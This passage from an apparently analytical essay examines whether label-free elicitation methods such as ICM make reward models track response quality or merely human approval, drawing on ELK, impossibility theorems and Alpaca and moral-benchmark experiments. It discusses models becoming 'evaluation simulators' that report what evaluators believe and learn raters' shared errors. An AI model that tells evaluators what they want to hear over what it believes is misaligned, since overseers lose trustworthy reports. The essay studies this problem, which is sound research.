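Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating directly. ARC makes pessimistic assumptions on purpose, because it wants strategies that work in the worst case, but it is less pessimistic about what will happen in practice. For proposals that compress the first model's state, it expects the best compression to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. A base model might be similarly mixed, labeling short sums by quality, because it can detect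 the mistakes immediately, and long essays by the impression they make.

A commenter on the post by Wen and colleagues described ICM as aimed at an average-case version of ELK. The commenter's enthusiasm would depend on how well ICM works when an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove theorems about ARC's contrast. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one given the model's own beliefs. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer its evaluator believes, where the evaluator may be a person or any other mechanism that checks answers.

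A model is "robustly capable" if it earns the most reward available under any change of circumstances. According to one theorem, every such model is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the model can learn. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, so a model that answers honestly loses reward wherever that guess is predictably wrong.

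Another theorem applies even if the evaluator is always right during training. Suppose an engineer correctly labels a collection of programs as working or broken. A model could learn to predict whether a program works or whether this engineer would label it as working. Both rules fit the training data perfectly and differ only on programs with bugs the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not distinguish between models that are equally capable on the training data, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer's labels. The theorem gives no probability for that outcome.

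Both theorems concern training on feedback, so neither applies directly to label-free preference data. ICM has one advantage over training on ordinary preference data, where every biased vote pushes a reward model towards approval. ICM has no such votes to learn from, although its base model has learned many common mistakes from text. But the ambiguity in the theorems remains, because two targets can give the same labels wherever anyone can check. ICM searches for the most predictable set of labels, which may favour one target over the other, but nobody has proved which.

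### Random errors and shared errors

One good reason to expect ICM's labels to follow quality is that many mistakes in human votes are random, as when a rater misreads a request or clicks the wrong button. A model can't predict such mistakes from other labels, so including them makes a set of labels less mutually predictable.

The effect is large. Take the same 100 pairs and suppose that the labels follow quality except for 20 random errors. Even a model that judged quality perfectly could do no better than give the correct response a probability of 0.8 every time. The sum is then

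$$100 \times (0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx -50.0$$

This is almost 28 nats below the quality labels' figure, or nearly 1,400 points of $U$ with $\alpha$ at 50. The approval labels in the earlier example also differed from the quality labels on 20 pairs, but their errors followed a pattern, unlike the errors here, and they scored higher than the quality labels.

The prompt is another reason for optimism, because it names qualities of the response and does not mention raters. In the example about bleach and aspirin, the word "harmless" ruled out reversed labels. But most raters would choose the safe responses too, so the example doesn't show whether the wording can rule out labels that follow approval.

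Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability enforces complex, probabilistic kinds of consistency that simple rules don't capture. If so, true claims have an advantage because they support one another, while separate mistakes need not. For example, anyone who accepts that 1,001 is prime has to reject that 7 × 143, 11 × 91 and 13 × 77 each equal 1,001. Also, if approval is quality plus bias, quality is in theory the shorter rule, because a model must represent both quality and bias to predict approval but doesn't need to represent bias to predict quality.

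That advantage disappears if the model can't judge quality immediately. ICM uses the probability that the next word is "True", so the model can't work through a problem first. Length, confidence and flattery are visible in a response without that work. On the 20 disputed pairs, the quality labels might require 20 separate calculations, whereas the single rule "choose the confident answer" gives all the approval labels.

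Unlike random errors, errors that most raters share therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn. The higher ratings that Hosking and colleagues found for assertive text may partly reflect such a pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise distinguish noise from systematic biases such as overconfidence, and the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies only to mistakes that a model can learn. Mutual predictability filters out disagreement among raters, so it may yield a cleaner version of what they typically approve of, including their shared errors.

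The labels might also follow a surface feature more closely than any rater does, and then the reward model would learn neither quality nor approval. When Canavan and colleagues chose one of two mathematical solutions at random and added a character's agreement to it, most methods became less accurate.

A more capable base model would not necessarily solve the problem. It would be better at recognizing that 7 divides 1,001, which makes the quality labels easier to predict, but it would also be better at predicting how a hurried rater would vote. The theory doesn't determine which of these improves faster, and the answer may differ between arithmetic and advice.

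### Replacing "better" with "raters would prefer"

One possible experiment would run ICM twice on the same pairs and change only the claim that the model judges, from "Response A is better than Response B" to "Most raters would prefer Response A to Response B". Each pair would need an independent answer key and a record of human votes, and researchers would look only at pairs where the votes disagree with the key.

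| Labels with "is better" | Labels with "raters would prefer" | What could explain this |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer key | Follow the votes | The model distinguishes quality from approval, and the wording selects between them |
| Follow the votes | Follow the votes | The model takes "better" to mean approval, or one surface feature decides the labels under both wordings |
| Follow the answer key | Follow the answer key | The model expects raters to judge correctly, or it ignores the change of wording |

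The first result would be good evidence that the original prompt elicits quality, at least on the kind of task tested. The third would also be reassuring about the original prompt, though it wouldn't show whether the model can predict raters' mistakes. To interpret the second, researchers could add a third wording that names a suspected feature, such as "Response A is more confident than Response B". If all three wordings gave nearly the same labels, confidence would be the most likely explanation.

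Treating the disputed pairs as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence. A model choosing at random on 20 independent pairs would match the answer key on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. But ICM searches for labels that fit together, so the 20 labels tend to change together, and one run may be closer to one observation than to 20. Researchers would have to repeat the search from different random starts and try several phrasings of each claim, in case the wording caused the difference.

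They could also skip the search. Using an answer key and the votes, they could put the full set of quality labels into the prompts, measure its mutual predictability, and do the same for the approval labels. Testing both sets of labels under both wordings would take 400 prompts for 100 pairs, with one claim from each pair. These measurements would replace the invented values of 0.80 and 0.85. If the quality labels scored higher under "is better" and the approval labels scored higher under "raters would prefer", the wording would be having its intended effect.

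Canavan and colleagues tested a comparable change of wording with political statements. When the wording changed from political stance to factual correctness, most methods still sorted the statements by stance. They did not test preference data or ICM itself, and a model may separate "better" from "popular with raters" more easily than it separates truth from politics. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that wording a prompt in terms of quality will elicit quality.

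## Agreement with human majority votes

On the Alpaca dataset, a reward model trained on ICM's labels agreed with human raters more often than one trained on the raters' own votes. The test uses human votes as the correct answers, so it measures only how well each reward model predicted approval. It doesn't show whether the base model identified better responses more accurately than the raters did.

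### The Alpaca experiment

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 2,048 training examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on the single human vote that comes with each training pair, and separately on GPT-4o's majority answer from ten judgments of each example. They tested all three reward models on 933 examples, using the majority of four human votes as the correct answer.

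The comparison also included the CCS probe, a linear classifier on the model's activations. Its reported result is for its best layer and the better of its two directions, an advantage the other methods lacked.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with the majority of four votes |
|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% |
| One human vote per pair | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| CCS, best layer and direction | 53.0% |

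ICM's lead of 2.5 points over the human labels amounts to about 23 of the 933 test examples. The scores are averages of three runs that varied by less than a point, but that variation doesn't reflect luck in the choice of test examples. If two equally good reward models gave different answers on 200 examples, chance alone would typically put one about 14 ahead, so ICM's lead is probably real but not large.

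Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did no better than the human labels because its training on human data limits its judgment of what is helpful and harmless. That explanation would suit a test of quality, but it fits this test poorly, because training on human data ought to help a model predict how people vote.

CCS did little better than guessing. Unlike ICM, it does not use mutual predictability, but this may not explain ICM's lead. Shrivastava and colleagues compared CCS with a probe modelled on mutual predictability, using a few other datasets, and the two did about equally well. CCS may do badly on Alpaca because probes are bad at detecting preferences, whatever they are trained to look for.

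Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels containing random errors, to rule out the possibility that Llama simply tolerates noise. On Alpaca, "accurate" means in agreement with human votes, so ICM's labels departed from the votes as often as the randomly perturbed ones did. Yet ICM's labels were more useful for predicting votes on new pairs. ICM may have labelled by quality where raters made mistakes, by a more consistent version of the raters' taste, or by some surface feature that the model favours. This comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

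### Who cast the votes

The votes appear to come from a project that Dubois, Li and colleagues describe in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty-four candidates judged 25 pairs on which most of the five student authors had agreed, and the researchers kept the 16 who matched the students' answers more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. The test therefore measures the approval of about 15 people who already judged rather like the researchers.

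The instructions told raters to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they preferred aesthetically, and then to decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference". Each rater therefore decided how much accuracy counted. Dubois and colleagues expected a comparison to take no more than a minute. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, a later benchmark built on the same project, raters typically took about 37 seconds, which left little time to look anything up.

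Dubois and colleagues found that these raters chose the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. The developers of AlpacaEval also read examples and concluded that their workers tended to favour such features over factual accuracy. They suspect that this preference comes from how they collected the votes and may not be true of people in general.

AlpacaEval includes a judge that always picks the longer response, regardless of content. On about 650 pairs with four human votes each, it agrees with the majority 62.2% of the time. Wen and colleagues' test set is a different size, so the rule may not do as well there, but if it did, it would account for about two-thirds of ICM's margin over guessing. Preferring longer responses isn't purely a bias, since they often contain more of what the user wanted. Still, a reward model could get a respectable score on this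 measure even if its ratings didn't depend on whether anything in a response is true.

Dubois and colleagues also used a reward model trained on these votes to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. After training, human raters preferred the assistant's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 55% of the time, up from 44%, and the responses were more than twice as long. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the original assistant replied that the German people made it. The trained one wrote a paragraph of history in which the city expanded under "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was chancellor of the German Empire and never mayor of Berlin. The paragraph is more informative than the one-line reply, and most people would probably prefer it, but someone reading for 37 seconds could easily miss the error. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether their training improved faithfulness or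 knowledge.

### How a predictor of votes can beat a voter

Suppose that in every pair, the population of raters as a whole prefers one response, and each individual rater independently votes for it 70% of the time. Four raters then vote on each test pair. All four choose the population's favourite with probability 0.2401, exactly three do so with probability 0.4116, and the vote ties with probability 0.2646. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority matches the population's preference with probability

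$$0.2401 + 0.4116 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2646) = 0.784$$

A reward model that always knew the population's preference would therefore score 78.4% on this test. A fresh human rater agrees with the majority when both side with the population or both go against it:

$$0.7 \times 0.784 + 0.3 \times 0.216 = 0.614$$

The perfect predictor of approval scores 17 points higher than the human, although it need not use any information about quality. It scores higher because it makes none of the random errors individual raters make. Wen and colleagues don't explain how they settled ties, which would affect about a quarter of the pairs in this example. If they had dropped the ties, the predictor would still lead, by 88.6% to 65.4%.

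In AlpacaEval's figures, a single human agrees with the majority of three other raters 65.7% of the time, while a judge based on GPT-4 agrees with the majority 69.2% of the time. The GPT-4 judge has persistent biases, including a bias toward long responses, but it is much more consistent than a person. Its higher score does not prove that it detects a kind of quality the raters miss.

A reward model trained on single votes can exceed a single rater's 61.4%, because random errors partly cancel out over many training examples. With enough votes it could approach 78.4%, but with about two thousand, three in ten of them against the population's preference, it would probably fall short. If a base model had learned roughly what people like from its pretraining text, it could label the same pairs with fewer random errors, and a reward model trained on those labels would outperform one trained on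 the votes. This would explain the result on Alpaca, where the model trained on the base model's labels did better, without assuming that the base model recognises quality where raters don't.

Dubois and colleagues have some evidence that more consistent labels help in this way. They trained one assistant on votes from a varied pool of language models, with a quarter of the votes flipped, and another on the consistent votes of GPT-4 with a single prompt. Human raters preferred the first assistant's responses to those of the older OpenAI model 43% of the time, and the second's 50% of the time. The two assistants' training votes differed in their judges as well as in their noise, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

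A reward model that tracked quality could get the same score as ICM. In the invented example, suppose that the better response is also the population's favourite in 81.7% of pairs. A perfect judge of quality would then agree with the four-vote majority with probability

$$0.817 \times 0.784 + 0.183 \times 0.216 = 0.680$$

A reward model that judged quality perfectly could get the same score as ICM, 68.0%. A reward model that aimed at approval but misjudged the population's preference on 18.3% of pairs would also get that score. The perfect judge of quality could improve its score only by learning which mistakes raters make. A developer who picked reward models by their results on this test would therefore favour predictors of approval.

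### How much room the votes leave

It is hard to say whether 68.0% is a good score, because the published agreement rate fits very different pictures of how the raters disagree. If opinion divides equally on every pair, agreement of 65.7% with a three-vote majority means that each rater sides with the population about 74% of the time. A perfect predictor of approval would then score about 83%. (The same holds for a four-vote majority, because a fourth vote with ties settled at random makes the majority no more reliable.)

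But disagreement may be concentrated in certain pairs. Suppose everyone agrees on 31% of pairs and votes at random on the rest. Raters would match the majority as often as before, but the best possible predictor would score only about 66%, because random votes can't be predicted. Real votes must fall between these extremes, so ICM might be close to the best possible score or 15 points below it.

The examples on which the reward model and the majority disagreed would be more informative than the overall score. With ICM's labels, there were about 300. In the invented example, even a perfect predictor of approval would disagree with the majority on about 200 of 933 because four votes are a small sample, so most such cases might mean little. The cases to check first are those in which all four raters chose one response and the reward model chose the other. If independent fact-checkers mostly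 sided with the reward model, that would be good evidence that it tracks quality on those pairs. The reward model would have been wrong about both quality and approval if they mostly sided with the raters.

### Random labels and larger training sets

Shrivastava and colleagues tried a prompt with one randomly labelled example on Alpaca, and it scored within a point of prompts with golden labels. Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K, where the model judges solutions to school mathematics problems. Prompts with random labels reached about 61%, while prompts with correct labels kept improving to about 68% as the number of examples grew to 16.

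Showing the model Alpaca's golden labels, which are human votes, taught it very little about how people would vote on other pairs. If the model had taken "more helpful and harmless" to mean quality by default, and quality often differed from the votes, then real votes in the prompt should have moved its answers towards approval and raised its score. That didn't happen, which fits a default that is already close to approval. But it also fits a model that can't work out the raters' habits from a few noisy votes, whatever its default is.

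The result is also in tension with Wen and colleagues' finding that random label errors substantially hurt performance. The two experiments differ in number of examples and prompt layout. One random label may be enough to show the model what kind of answer to give, while many random errors in a long list of examples might lead it to infer a rule that doesn't exist. Neither study tests this explanation.

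On the small training sets, simple methods also did well in fine-tuning. Shrivastava and colleagues had the base model make zero-shot predictions, enforced consistency between them and fine-tuned on the result. This nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.

The results were different on the full training sets, which are more than ten times larger. Fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 points on both Alpaca and GSM8K. Most of the label-free methods tested gained nothing, and the rest gained less than 10 points. For some methods, accuracy fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. This happened when the model kept producing new labels as it trained, so that its mistakes could feed back into its training. Using a fixed set of labels prevented the drop, but even then bootstrapping and prompts with random labels brought no improvement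 with the larger sets. The researchers did not run ICM at this size.

Human votes therefore contain a learnable pattern that these label-free methods missed. This is some evidence against the idea that a base model already contains a complete, extractable predictor of these raters' approval. The label-free models may have missed the raters' particular tastes, such as their liking for lists, or they may have lacked skill at telling good responses from bad ones, which votes teach when raters vote well. The similar gain on GSM8K makes the second possibility hard to dismiss, because the labels there mark correct reasoning, not taste.

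Shrivastava and colleagues caution that their tests took place under idealised conditions, including the absence of any common feature more salient than the ground truth. For Alpaca the "ground truth" is the vote, so this condition means that no common feature was easier for the model to pick up than human approval. That suits an experiment on approval, but it leaves out cases where a correct answer is less conspicuous than a popular one.

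### A rerun that rose and then fell

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM itself with the official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished labelling 256 examples. On a second task, in which the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote, accuracy rose to about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. Other researchers told Shrivastava's team that they had run into similar problems.

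Stopping the search at 75% accuracy wouldn't fix the method, because knowing when to stop takes correct labels, which a label-free method isn't supposed to have. If the search was working as intended, it kept looking for coherent labels while those labels moved away from the human votes. Labels can apparently become no better than chance at predicting approval without the search correcting them. A fault in the code or the prompt layout might also have caused the fall, so the rerun is better evidence of the method's fragility than of what it optimizes for.

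Wen and colleagues had also thought their results looked too good to be true. They repeated the experiment several times on different datasets and ran ICM on a copy of the data without labels, to make sure none had leaked in. One co-author reproduced the findings with separate code and a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These checks make it unlikely that the original scores were an accident, but they don't show that another team can get the same scores from the published code.

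In a note on the online post about Wen and colleagues' paper, Fabien Roger, who co-wrote both studies, said he was "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". He had at first been excited by a probe that combined consistency with mutual predictability and nearly matched training on correct labels. He doubts the explanation for why the method works but does not withdraw the reported scores.

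If he is right, the hoped-for mechanism, in which true judgments win because they support one another, explains little of the result on Alpaca. Most of the 68.0% would come from the base model's initial interpretation of "more helpful and harmless", made consistent by the asymmetry rule. Whether the labels follow quality or approval would depend on that interpretation.

### Whose moral judgments?

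Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities that ICM can bring out. As with Alpaca, how to interpret their scores depends on where the answers come from.

The first benchmark, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on claims about everyday conduct, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." On a sample of 2,024 claims, ICM's labels agreed with the recorded judgments at least 81% of the time for every model. The Norm Bank was released as a description of what participants thought, not as a standard of what is right, so its answer key records approval. The difference hardly matters for politeness, which depends largely on what people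 think, but it matters more for a practice that most participants accept and that might still be wrong.

The second benchmark, ETHICS, keeps only judgments on which people largely agree. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote short scenarios, and several people labelled each one. The creators discarded ambiguous cases, for example by requiring four of five raters to agree. They took longer cases from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and again kept those on which the votes largely agreed. This filtering removes disputed questions but not mistakes that nearly everyone in the group makes.

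ICM's scores on ETHICS varied widely by type of question. On commonsense morality, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% with zero-shot prompting to 96% with ICM, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 65% to 86%. On the utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, the same two models reached only 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of weighing outcomes. But everyday verdicts such as "What I did was clearly wrong" are also the kind people write most often, so a model that had only learned common opinion should do well on them too.

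Their third benchmark, which does not depend on votes, counts how often a model fails to affirm a group's rights. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 statements. The base models failed 11.97% of the time on average, chat models 9.85%, and ICM's labels 4.1%. The improvement is substantial, but the design of the benchmark suits ICM unusually well. Each right appears 213 times with only the name of the group changed, and the expected answer is always the same. Because ICM favors labels that can be predicted from one another, it will tend to give near-identical statements the same label, which corrects the wrong labels as long as most are right to begin with.

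This benchmark also shows that an answer key can differ from approval and still not measure truth. Half of the experiment uses statements about the world as it is, such as "people from this country have the right to leave it", and the countries include North Korea. A model that denied the statement for North Koreans might be describing their situation accurately, but the benchmark would count the denial as bias. All the models failed less often when the statements were about what rights people *should* have.

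Alizadeh and colleagues then trained a reward model for moral judgments. They used ICM to label 4,000 examples from the Norm Bank and trained a first reward model, based on Mistral, on those labels. They used that model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples, then trained the final reward model on the whole set. It agreed with the held-out human judgments 71.3–75.4% of the time, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. This is lower than the 81% that ICM's labels reached on the earlier sample, so some accuracy may have been lost by training each model on the previous model's labels.

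In the last step, they used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. After 10,000 episodes, the assistant trained with the label-free reward model won 71.7% of direct comparisons against the one trained with human labels. They take this as a sign that it had learned to give morally aligned responses. The result is puzzling because the label-free reward model was no better than the other at predicting human moral judgments, and they don't say who or what judged the comparisons. If the judge tended to favor the same responses as the label-free model, such a large win would be unsurprising. If people judged, the assistant may have learned to write responses that people approve of, which it could do with or without better moral judgment.

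## Experiments in which the wanted preference is not the obvious one

The answer keys for Alpaca and the moral benchmarks record judgments that many people share, so a base model could have learned them from its training text. Other experiments use answer keys that a model is less likely to match by default, such as those based on one person's taste, the views of a minority, or the truth of statements whose political slant is easier to see than their truth.

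### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for their own method, ICM. They imagined someone who really likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and used tailored prompts and a filter so that only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". That poem counted as the better one, but the task description asked only which poem was better. ICM, running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did no better than guessing.

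The labels ICM missed were coherent. "The poem with the sun in it is better" obeys the asymmetry rule, and a model that has inferred the rule can predict every label from the others. If it gave each label a probability of 0.99, the predictability sum for 100 pairs would be about −1, far above the −16 of the approval labels in the earlier invented example. But ICM's search adds whichever label the model assigns the highest probability. If the model reads "better" as "better written", the early labels will reflect rhyme or imagery, and the search is unlikely to reach the high-scoring set that follows the sun. Wen and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of salience, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

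Chance accuracy could also come from averaging across runs. The rule "the poem without the sun is better" is exactly as coherent as its opposite, and if some runs learned one rule and others learned the other, the average would also be close to 50%. The scores of individual runs would distinguish these explanations, because a run that had learned either rule would score near 0% or near 100%.

Under both explanations, ICM could not recover a private preference that nobody had stated. The test doesn't show whether ICM follows quality or approval, because the rule about the sun was arbitrary. A perfect judge of poetry and a perfect predictor of what most readers like would both score about 50% on these pairs.

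A few labelled examples might have been enough. Suppose the model considers 1,024 features that the person might care about, all equally likely, and each feature favours one poem or the other at random. One labelled pair rules out about half of them, so ten pairs leave one. Real votes are less reliable. If the person follows the rule in only 80% of votes, each vote carries

$$1 + 0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28$$

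bits of information instead of one, and identifying the feature takes about 36 votes. At 70% it takes about 84. A method with no votes at all has to rely on its default.

### Predicting one person's votes

People differ in what they want from a chatbot. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from many countries, users rated responses from 1 to 100. *PEARL* (2026) compares the average ratings users gave each of 21 models. Even for the model they agreed on most, the standard deviation between users was more than 13 points. Some of this spread must come from users asking different questions, and some from generous and harsh raters, who may still prefer the same response in a given pair.

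*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models predict individual users' choices. It uses data from 723 users of PRISM and 131 of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. It keeps only users with at least five preference pairs, requests that left room for personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing would score 50%.

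| Information available to the model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| The user's demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| Selected examples of the user's past votes | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Training on many users' votes, with no personal information | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same training, plus a written description of the user | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The fourth row describes an ordinary reward model, which predicts the approval of users in general. It predicted these users' individual preferences better than every method that relied on a person's own history without this training. Adding a description of the user that a language model had inferred from past votes raised its accuracy by less than a point, well within the margin of error.

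The comparison is a little unfair to the untrained judges, because Ryan and colleagues selected pairs on which such judges disagreed. This selection was bound to make the judges' accuracy low, but it did not put the reward model trained on votes at the same disadvantage. The reward model also failed to predict more than a third of PRISM votes. Some of these votes may reflect stable personal tastes and others inconsistency. Asking users to repeat some comparisons would show how much is inconsistency.

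Ryan and colleagues also varied the number of past votes in the prompt from 2 to 15. On Chatbot Arena, each extra vote added almost 0.8 points, and five votes were enough for the judge to do better than it did with none. If the gain continued at that rate, matching the ordinary reward model would take more than twenty votes per person, but the median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark had seven. If those seven votes were 80% reliable, they would carry about two bits of information, enough to narrow 1,024 possible tastes to roughly 270.

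Other researchers allow more examples. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) gives its method 50 pairs from each new user in a test on summaries of Reddit posts. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also allows 50 examples in one experiment, but its "users" are publicly available reward models. These can supply any number of votes, although they may differ from one another in simpler ways than people do.

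A benchmark for personal taste can also reward general quality by accident. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write two responses to each of 2,830 requests. One followed a list of what a particular user wanted, and the other deliberately avoided it. Human graders gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the second about 1.5. The reward models tested normally saw nothing about the user, so the models should have scored about 50% if the pairs differed only in personal fit. One widely used 8-billion-parameter reward model scored between 67% and 72%, depending on the subject.

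Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what one user wants and what people generally want. Another reason may be that the graders also rated the responses that followed the user's wishes as more helpful in general, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 75.9%, but its result is hard to interpret because it also wrote the responses. Methods built for personalisation scored between about 49% and 68%. They had little to learn from because the benchmark has only one request per user.

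### Do base models follow individuals more easily?

Label-free reward models start from base models, which may be easier to steer towards an unusual preference than models that have had instruction tuning, the further training that turns them into assistants. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt contained several outputs from one source, often one person's survey answers, and the model had to predict the next. In 76 comparisons across three model families, the tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 and significantly more accurate in 7. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that tuning may bias a model too strongly for a few examples to override.

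The advantage was less clear for votes between chatbots, the task closest to a reward model's. With up to three examples from the same person, the tuned version of Gemma 3 12B predicted 44.6% of votes correctly and the base version 38.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 39.5% and 36.0%. The base version of Qwen3 14B did better than the tuned one, with 52.0% against 46.3%. Chatbot Arena also lets users declare a tie, which probably explains the scores below 50%. A base model may be able to model a wider range of tastes, but three votes are seldom enough to identify which one a person has.

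### Naming a group in the prompt

A preference that ICM could not discover may become easy to elicit once the prompt specifies whose preference it is. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ICM labelled claims such as "The majority of Republicans would answer this question as…", followed by a possible answer. The researchers then gave the labelled claims to a chat model as examples and tested it on new questions.

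Without examples, the chat model matched a country's most common answer to survey questions 63.9% of the time. With ICM's labels as examples, it reached 71.7%, and with the real survey answers, 71.2%. For American political groups, the figures were 69.5%, 81.9% and 81.0%. When the model chose responses for four styles of user, such as people who want direct, concise answers, it scored 78.7% with ICM's labels and 79.2% with real ones.

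The correct answer to these prompts is whatever most of the group says, so answering them means predicting approval. A base model evidently contains good estimates of what some groups think, and ICM can elicit them when prompted to. Label-free methods can therefore learn to predict approval. These experiments don't test whether they also do so when the prompt asks which response is "better".

ICM's labels were about 90% accurate for Republicans and 89% for Democrats but only 76% for Independents, whose views are harder to infer from one another. The labels did not significantly improve accuracy for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. The researchers suggest that pretraining text may contain too little information, or biased information, about populations with little presence on the internet.

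A few human answers helped with the weakest cases. The researchers found the survey question whose label ICM could predict least confidently from the others, fixed that label to the real answer and ran the search again. They did this once in each of four splits of the data, using four human labels per country. Nigeria gained the most, with accuracy rising to 70%, compared with only 42% when they fixed the labels of randomly chosen questions instead.

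The gain with one label per split is surprisingly large. Two coherent accounts of Nigerian opinion may have been nearly tied in the search, so that fixing one label was enough to select the right one. The researchers used a single random seed for all these runs, so luck in the search could also explain part of the gain.

Even a correct prediction of a group's preferences describes only an average. This answer key would mark a Nigerian's own answers wrong if he or she disagreed with most Nigerians. Knowing a person's group may also do little to predict that person's preferences. In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, adding a PRISM user's demographic details slightly lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter judge, although it helped two smaller ones.

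### A professor's opinion on a maths problem

The person who liked the sun never said so. Canavan and colleagues studied cases where the prompt does state what to look for, but the examples contain another feature that a model may find easier to use. Their maths test used GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model judged which solution was "more correct", and the researchers added one distraction at a time:

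- In the first version, the prompt said "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the solutions.
- In the second, one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- In the third, one solution was in the past or future tense.

They picked the solution at random each time, so the distraction carried no information about which one was correct.

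Using Llama 3.1 8B, they compared prompting methods, including bootstrapped few-shot labelling, with linear probes, which read a judgment from the model's activations. The probes included CCS and one based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations for "true" and "false" versions of the claims differ most. For probes trained without labels, they reported the better of the two possible directions, as Wen and colleagues did for CCS. This somewhat inflates the results for those probes.

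The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation, and within 2 points with the changed tense.

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose a method gets 80% of the original problems right, and on a fraction $f$ of the altered ones it just sides with the professor. The professor is right half the time, so accuracy becomes

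$$0.8(1 - f) + 0.5f = 0.8 - 0.3f$$

A 10-point fall then means the method followed the professor on a third of the problems. A 5-point fall would mean a sixth, and a 2-point fall a fifteenth.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to setting quality against approval, because the prompt contains a person's endorsement of an answer that may be wrong. It still falls short of testing predicted approval, because the endorsement comes from one professor and the methods did not have to predict what a typical rater would think of the solutions. It is also reasonable to give weight to a professor's answer. Outside this dataset, professors get school mathematics right far more than half the time, and a method without labels cannot learn that this one doesn't. The result is most worrying for tasks where nobody knows the answer, because there a model might defer to whatever opinion the request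 mentions.

### Political leaning and toxicity

Canavan and colleagues had to add the distraction to the maths test, but they also used two datasets that already contained a rival feature. One of these, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. They arranged the data so that a statement's political leaning was uncorrelated with its truth. Sorting by leaning alone would therefore give about 50% accuracy on truth.

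When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods correctly followed political leaning. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels more closely than the truth labels.

The model may have sorted the statements by political leaning because it preferred that feature to truth, or because it couldn't identify which statements were true. Checking a politician's claim may take a specific figure or date, which an 8-billion-parameter model that has to answer immediately will often lack. The choice of subject and words, however, usually reveals the speaker's side. If the model can't separate true statements from false ones, leaning may be the only coherent pattern it can use. A reward model that has to judge long factual answers could have the same problem.

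The second dataset, Civil Comments, consists of comments from a news site. The researchers asked whether a comment was toxic or, in a separate run, whether it was sexually explicit. With one exception, the methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation here than on the first dataset, because recognising explicit language takes no specialist knowledge.

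That exception was bootstrapped few-shot labelling, which is the most relevant of these methods to label-free reward models because it is the most similar to ICM. It ignored the rival feature in Civil Comments but followed it in LIAR, where the wanted answer was harder to judge.

None of these tests closely resembles a working reward model. Most involve judging whether a claim is true or false, and neither of the two text datasets involves a choice between responses. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself or fine-tune any model on the labels. If the labels followed the professor, a reward model trained on them would probably learn to do the same, but the experiments don't show whether fine-tuning would weaken or strengthen this tendency. A larger model might be less affected by distractions, but it would also be better at recognising both truth and political slant.

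### Questions with no correct answer

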